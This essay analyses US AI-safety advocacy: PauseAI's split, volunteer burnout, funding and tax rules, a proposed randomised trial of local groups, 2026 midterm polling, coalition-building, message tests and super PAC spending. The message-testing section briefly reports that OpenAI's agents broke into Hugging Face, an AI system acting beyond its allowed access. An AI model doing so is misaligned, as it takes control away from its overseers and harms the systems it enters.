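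The split was especially awkward for Americans who wanted to join that autumn. They could choose the American organisation, which the international one had disowned, or wait for the international one to expand into the United States. PauseAI's newer rules let it withdraw a chapter's right to the name, which should make such disputes easier to settle, though a chapter that loses the name may still take its volunteers with it. Independent coalitions have an advantage here, because if one in Cleveland embarrassed itself, the one in Pittsburgh could truthfully say that it had nothing to do with it.

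### Control and burnout

PauseAI asks local groups to pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important ones to the international communications director. This reduces the risk that a new volunteer says something wrong or alarming on television. But it also takes away some of the responsibility that, in Han's research, helped keep members active. A reasonable compromise would be to decide a few things centrally, such as the main demand and the ban on violence, and leave the rest to the volunteers.

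Burnout is a particular danger in a movement whose members think humanity may have only a few years left, because any evening off can seem irresponsible. Fournes worked for PauseAI full time and unpaid for two years, which few people could afford or would want to do. When Paul Gorski and colleagues interviewed American animal rights activists who had burned out, many blamed conflict with other activists as well as the work. The PauseAI split may therefore have driven away volunteers who had no part in the argument.

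A group with two leaders from the start would have a better chance of surviving the loss of its founder. PauseAI's guide recommends finding a partner because it makes the work easier and more fun.

### Donors and tax law

PauseAI has depended on very few grants. In its June appeal, it said it wanted to hire a fundraising director so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". One commenter on the split claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of money for AI safety, had stopped funding advocacy and had refused to fund anything resembling a call for violence, even jokes. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI Global nervous about offending funders. The claim is unconfirmed, but a group that relies on one or two large donors has reason to be careful around them.

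Much more money may soon be available. Leicht expects employees of frontier developers to become very rich as their companies go public, and says many of them want to spend money on AI policy. He worries that it will all go to a handful of Washington organisations and provoke a backlash. Funding local groups would be one way to spread it more widely, but critics could call those groups astroturf if most of their money came from people who got rich at OpenAI or Anthropic.

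Members' dues would be better for a group's independence, but they wouldn't pay for everything. If each of 435 groups had 20 members paying $5 a month, dues would raise about $520,000 a year, less than a fifth of the $2.9 million that the 29 organisers would cost.

American tax law also affects who can fund lobbying and election work. Donors to a charity, known as a 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts from their taxes as long as the charity follows certain rules. It can't support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Many charities choose a rule that sets the lobbying limit in dollars. Under this rule, a charity that spends $1 million a year on its work may spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, including at most $43,750 on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors can't deduct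 their gifts.

These limits restrict volunteers less than they seem to. Under the dollar rule the charity counts only what it spends, so Blair's unpaid hours wouldn't count, though a paid organiser's time preparing volunteers to lobby would. Teaching people about AI isn't lobbying. Asking for a treaty generally isn't either until the president's representatives begin negotiating it, because the rules don't treat it as legislation before then. Asking a congressman to introduce a resolution does count as lobbying.

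Humans in Control has a charity that trains volunteers and supports chapters, and a separate organisation that pays for work with candidates that the charity can't legally fund. This arrangement makes sense for a national body with lawyers, but a city coalition is better off staying small and unpaid for as long as it can, or letting a larger organisation handle the money.

### What a fair trial would look like

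Ten more success stories like Blair's wouldn't show that his method works, because most failures would go unreported. The most eager volunteers may also live where the representative is already sympathetic.

A trial would need to test whether groups survive without an exceptional founder and whether they change what legislators do. To study survival, a national organisation could follow every group that started in a given period, including those that never held a second meeting. After a year, it would count how many still met, had visited their representative's office and had a second person able to take over. It should publish its definition of success at the start so that it isn't tempted to count inactive groups later.

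The organisation could test the effect on legislators by making some volunteers wait. It would advertise for group leaders across the country and pair the districts where someone suitable applied, matching them by party, the closeness of the last election, the representative's committees and anything the representative had already said about AI. A coin toss would decide which district in each pair got a group immediately and which waited a year. Both districts would have an eager volunteer, so having one couldn't explain a difference between them. Few volunteers would lose much by waiting, since no organisation could train them all at once.

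The outcomes should be ones anyone can check, such as co-sponsoring a named bill or making a public statement that meets a written definition. Someone who doesn't know which districts had groups should judge the statements. A good relationship with an aide shouldn't count as an outcome, however useful it is. If a group collapses, its district should stay in the results, because a method is less useful if its groups often collapse.

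The main difficulty with a trial is the number of districts it would need. Suppose 10% of representatives would co-sponsor a bill without a local group and 20% would with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need nearly 200 districts with a group and nearly 200 without, which together make up almost the whole House. With 30 of each, it could reliably detect only a jump from 10% to about 40%. Carefully pairing similar districts would help a little. State legislatures would be a better place to start, since there are more than 7,000 state legislators and many of them will vote on AI bills.

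Representatives also talk to one another. If a group persuaded one representative, who then persuaded a colleague in a waiting district, the trial would underestimate the group's effect. National news would affect both halves of the trial equally. Professional lobbyists such as ControlAI's would have to treat the two halves alike, or at least record which offices they had visited.

A smaller trial could compare the ways of growing. A national organisation could again assign new groups at random, giving some only a handbook and others regular help from a paid organiser. If the organiser raised the share of groups still active after a year from 30% to 60%, about 40 groups of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. Donors could then use the result to decide whether to spend the $2.9 million.

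## Can public concern be turned into a coalition and votes?

Most Americans want the government to restrain AI, but few choose a candidate mainly on that issue. AI mattered in the November 2026 elections largely because of data centers, though nobody knows how many votes it changed. Parents, unions, churches and AI safety groups have opposed the industry together, but they have found it much harder to agree on what they would give up to get a law passed.

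### What the polls measure

In an NBC survey cited by Understanding AI, 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% had a negative one. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) reports that more than 75% told CNN in September that they had fears or concerns about AI's growth, and seven in ten told Gallup they opposed building data centers in their communities. Similarly, two-thirds wanted AI development to slow down in the Ipsos poll that Max Blair cited in Pittsburgh.

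Opinions like these give campaigners little power if people don't base their votes on them. If a House race has 300,000 voters and AI decides the vote of only 1% of them, a candidate who sides with the industry risks at most 3,000 votes, even if 70% of voters want AI regulated. The loss would be smaller than that, because some of those 3,000 agree with the candidate and others would never have voted for that party. The industry's money might easily buy enough advertising to make up for it. But 3,000 votes could matter in a very close race, or in a primary, where fewer people vote and all the candidates belong to the same party.

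After the November election, many people cited an NBC exit poll as evidence that AI had become a bigger issue. In it, 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reached its verdict from exit polling like this. But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI at the very bottom of the list of what drove people's votes, as its founder told a webinar described by Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The polls asked different questions. CBS News (2026) published exit poll results for both kinds:

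| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much did data centers matter? | 56% said crucial or major |
| CBS exit poll | How much did government corruption matter? | About 90% said at least major |
| CBS exit poll | Which issue on a list mattered most? | The economy, then the state of democracy |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% said AI |

Voters who rate issues one at a time can call many of them major, and 56% is well behind the roughly 90% for corruption and the cost of living. When voters have to pick one issue, very few choose AI. Both results can be right, because many people may count support for data centers against a candidate without giving it much weight. Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

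The NBC question may also be a poor measure of concern about AI safety. News reports differ on whether it covered data centers alone or "AI and data centers". In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

### Why voters' reasons are weak evidence

People are often poor judges of why they voted the way they did. Someone who always votes for Democrats may sincerely say in November that data centers mattered, even though their vote was never in doubt. President Trump's unpopularity would also have helped Democrats even if nobody had mentioned AI. His approval rating was 38% in early exit polls, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their choice for the House.

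People's opinions on an issue don't always decide their votes. Most Republican voters opposed having a data center nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Even a very large poll can't rule out that voters misjudge their own motives. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) used a poll with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but that margin covers only the chance of interviewing an unrepresentative group of voters.

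A better test would compare the vote gains of Democrats who campaigned on data centers with those of Democrats in similar districts who didn't. Even that would be imperfect, since candidates presumably chose the issue where they expected it to win votes.

Local ballot measures are stronger evidence because voters were deciding only about data centers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41, although these votes took place where the issue was already contentious. Politicians' behaviour before the election is also evidence. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new data center permits. He had no obvious reason to do this unless he thought votes were at stake. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium and called his pause one "in name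 only".

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, even though they strongly opposed data centers, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

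### How broad should the coalition be?

If so few people vote on AI, safety groups could join forces with everyone who has a complaint about it, as an essay in Transformer argued in April 2026. The essay said that AI safety had long excluded the public by design, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals had filled the gap. It recommended starting with job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance, which people already worry about, and using those worries to introduce the subject of extinction. Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that these were what people were "feeling right now", which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

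Humans First also showed early on how hard this would be when, in the same month as the essay, it gave up trying to hold left and right together. A coalition can include people who would never join the same organisation, and that may be the only practical way to bring the two sides together here.

In 2026 Leicht added a more specific objection to his earlier warning about crude slogans and unworkable proposals. He thought the alliance that defeated the ban on state AI laws was "almost impossibly broad", which made it very good at blocking things. But he also thought its child safety groups, unions and populists would never trade those state laws for federal rules on frontier AI. He thinks this is partly why safety groups rejected the House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan so forcefully.

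Leicht's best evidence is Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertising against Trahan, which he says linked overriding state laws to murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements support his complaint about crude messages but weaken his case against a mass movement, because a professional organisation in Washington paid for them and keeping volunteers out would not have prevented them.

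Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the groups in a movement can differ as long as they share an aim. She told Transformer that climate groups disagree about tactics but all want to limit warming, and suggested that AI groups meet regularly to look for a common goal of their own. Felix de Simone says PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. The rule seems sensible because a parent and a researcher can support the same bill for different reasons, but it also limits who will join. A union that wants to protect its members' jobs, for example, may see little point in a pause that leaves today's AI in use.

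More than 40 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and ControlAI. Organisations commit to little by signing a declaration, though, and legislators can learn almost nothing from it about which bill the signatories would accept.

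A letter to Senate leaders that September was more specific. It asked for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. Its signatories, listed by ARI (2026), included Common Cause, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Humans in Control. So a broad coalition can ask for serious regulation of frontier AI. But signing didn't require any group to give anything up, and the third demand rules out the kind of bargain Leicht favours. The coalition will face a harder test if Congress offers strong safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws.

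Elections can also put allies on opposite sides, because people who agree about the danger of AI may disagree about almost everything else that matters in a primary. In North Carolina, Bernie Sanders endorsed Nida Allam's Democratic primary challenge to Representative Valerie Foushee. A super PAC belonging to Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards, spent more than $1.6 million helping Foushee, who narrowly won. Six months later, Sanders introduced the bill to ban superintelligence.

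### Which message moves people?

Social Change Lab tested messages about harms from AI in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Participants read about different harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index appears to be relative because the top score is exactly 100, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that extinction moved only a seventh as many people as environmental harm. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

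This is the best available evidence for starting with present harms, but it has limits. The trial took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the public an example of developers losing control. It was also British, and people may respond differently to a neighbour than to a survey. The message that gets the most signatures may also lead people to demand something else. Someone worried about the environment might sign a petition for AI regulation and then campaign only for data centers to use less water.

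Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested the opposite worry, that talking about extinction distracts people from present harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good news for extinction campaigners who want allies. Transformer's argument also depends on the reverse, that people who join over jobs or children come to care about extinction, and neither study shows this.

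The best message probably also depends on the audience. ControlAI won support in Britain by talking about extinction, but its staff could explain the subject to politicians in meetings, whereas a volunteer at a street stall has about a minute. A local group could sensibly start with whatever worries the person it is talking to, as long as it is open about its own worry over extinction.

### The money

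Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. This strategy can also influence politicians the group never attacks, because they see what happened to a colleague.

In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at more than $75 million. The larger figure may include pledges, or money for the group's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The Brockmans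 withdrew a pledge of another $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Most of their candidates won. By one count from the summer, reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. These records are less impressive than they look, because a super PAC can choose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

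### Alex Bores's primary

Public First's loss came in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had championed the state's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, about 42% of all their primary spending.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending for him vary more. HR NEWS (2026) reports about $13.2 million from Public First, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million. Fortune (2026) puts the total from all super PACs that favour AI safety at $19 million. By any of these estimates, the super PACs supporting Bores outspent the one attacking him by at least 60%.

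Bores lost on June 23. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1%. Leading the Future's advertising against him may not have been the reason. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Some observers thought the attacks had even helped Bores by letting him run as the candidate the AI industry feared.

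The result is also weak evidence about whether voters reward politicians who regulate AI. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so a voter who cared about it could choose either man. The industry had spent $8 million to defeat his opponent, but Lasher also supports AI regulation. In his victory speech, he told both sets of AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future may still have achieved part of what it wanted. Leicht says that high-profile industry spending led some candidates to stop talking about AI. A state legislator who watched the race might also decide that a bill like the RAISE Act wasn't worth the trouble, and no election result would show it. But Manny Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign in Colorado and won a seat in the House. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded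 in July that AI alone was not yet deciding races.

### The retreat

Both networks spent far less after the primaries. By October 26 they had put about $8.5 million into the general election, most of it from Leading the Future. Only 5% of their direct spending over the whole campaign had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes the low general-election spending to the public's growing dislike of the industry, and quotes the watchdog group Public Citizen as saying the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers.

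That explains Leading the Future's caution better than Public First's. Public First was on the popular side, and Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. But its association with Anthropic may have become a liability too. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters by the progressive firm Data for Progress, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from AI super PACs, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. People exaggerate this sort of thing to pollsters, but a candidate might still reasonably avoid the risk.

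Near the end of the campaign, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Graham might have lost even without the industry's help, since Democrats were winning in many places where they usually don't. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough to try again to influence Congress.

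### Large donors on the side of regulation

Super PAC totals suggest that the groups that wanted more AI regulation were not short of money, which doesn't fit campaigners' occasional description of these elections as the public against the AI industry. Pro-AI groups spent about $29 million on candidates, according to a Newsweek count reported by Financial Express. AI safety groups had spent $48 million, according to an Axios figure quoted in Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back*, a commentary hostile to them. The two counts may use different methods and dates, and Bores's race accounts for much of the second. Both leave out the far larger sums that technology investors gave directly to party causes, mostly Republican ones.

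Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but it also has a commercial interest in their content, as OpenAI's president does. A local group that campaigns beside Public First should be ready to answer the same questions about donors that Humans First has faced.

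Two newer organisations tried to compete with the industry without relying on an AI company's name. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). It then announced a $1.1 million project to study how to talk to voters about AI. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June, had raised $11.7 million together with its nonprofit. In October it began a campaign against industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

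On the same day, Guardrails Action published a letter telling candidates to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition", as Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. The election was less than four weeks away, so the group had little time to carry out the threat. Candidates would also want to know who would be mobilised. A super PAC can buy advertisements, but it can't easily find 200 people in a district who will ask about AI at a public meeting. Local groups might be able to, and that is the most useful thing they could add to an election in which both sides already have plenty of money.

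### Will it become a Democratic issue?

Democrats came out of the election believing they had the advantage on AI. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said that voters had not known which party to trust at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now had the lead. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power had an interest in that result, but Republican strategists drew a similar lesson. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes a Republican lobbyist as saying that her party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all".

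Republican leaders had helped bring this about. In September Trump chose a voluntary agreement with AI companies over binding rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson also favoured voluntary commitments, and suggested that local opposition to data centers was "a Chinese psyop", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Newsweek found that the industry's critics had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

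Republican voters who now dislike data centers may change their minds if opposing them comes to seem like something Democrats do. Climate change has divided the parties in this way, and Felix de Simone said AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". Citizens' Climate Lobby spent years being polite to both parties but won only one Republican co-sponsor in the House for its carbon fee.

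AI hasn't divided voters and politicians neatly by party so far. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has broken with Trump over the industry and may run for president. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democrat wrote a bill to track jobs lost to AI, and Marsha Blackburn's change of mind helped save the states' AI laws in 2025. Lau and colleagues report that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference after the election that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation.

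But these Republicans don't all want the same thing. Hawley talks mostly about jobs and Blackburn about children and artists, and neither concern leads directly to a pause on frontier development. Abbott's defeat may also discourage other Republicans. He moved toward his voters on data centers and lost, so others could conclude either that changing sides doesn't help or that he did it too late.

How much the division matters depends on what a group wants. In November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, so a liability or child-safety law could pass in those states without any Republican votes. A federal law would need a few Republican senators and probably Trump's signature. A treaty, which takes two-thirds of the Senate, would need at least 11 Republicans even if all 56 Democrats supported it. Groups that want a treaty therefore have the most to lose if AI becomes a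 Democratic cause, and they need volunteers in states like Missouri and Tennessee who can talk to their own Republican senators.
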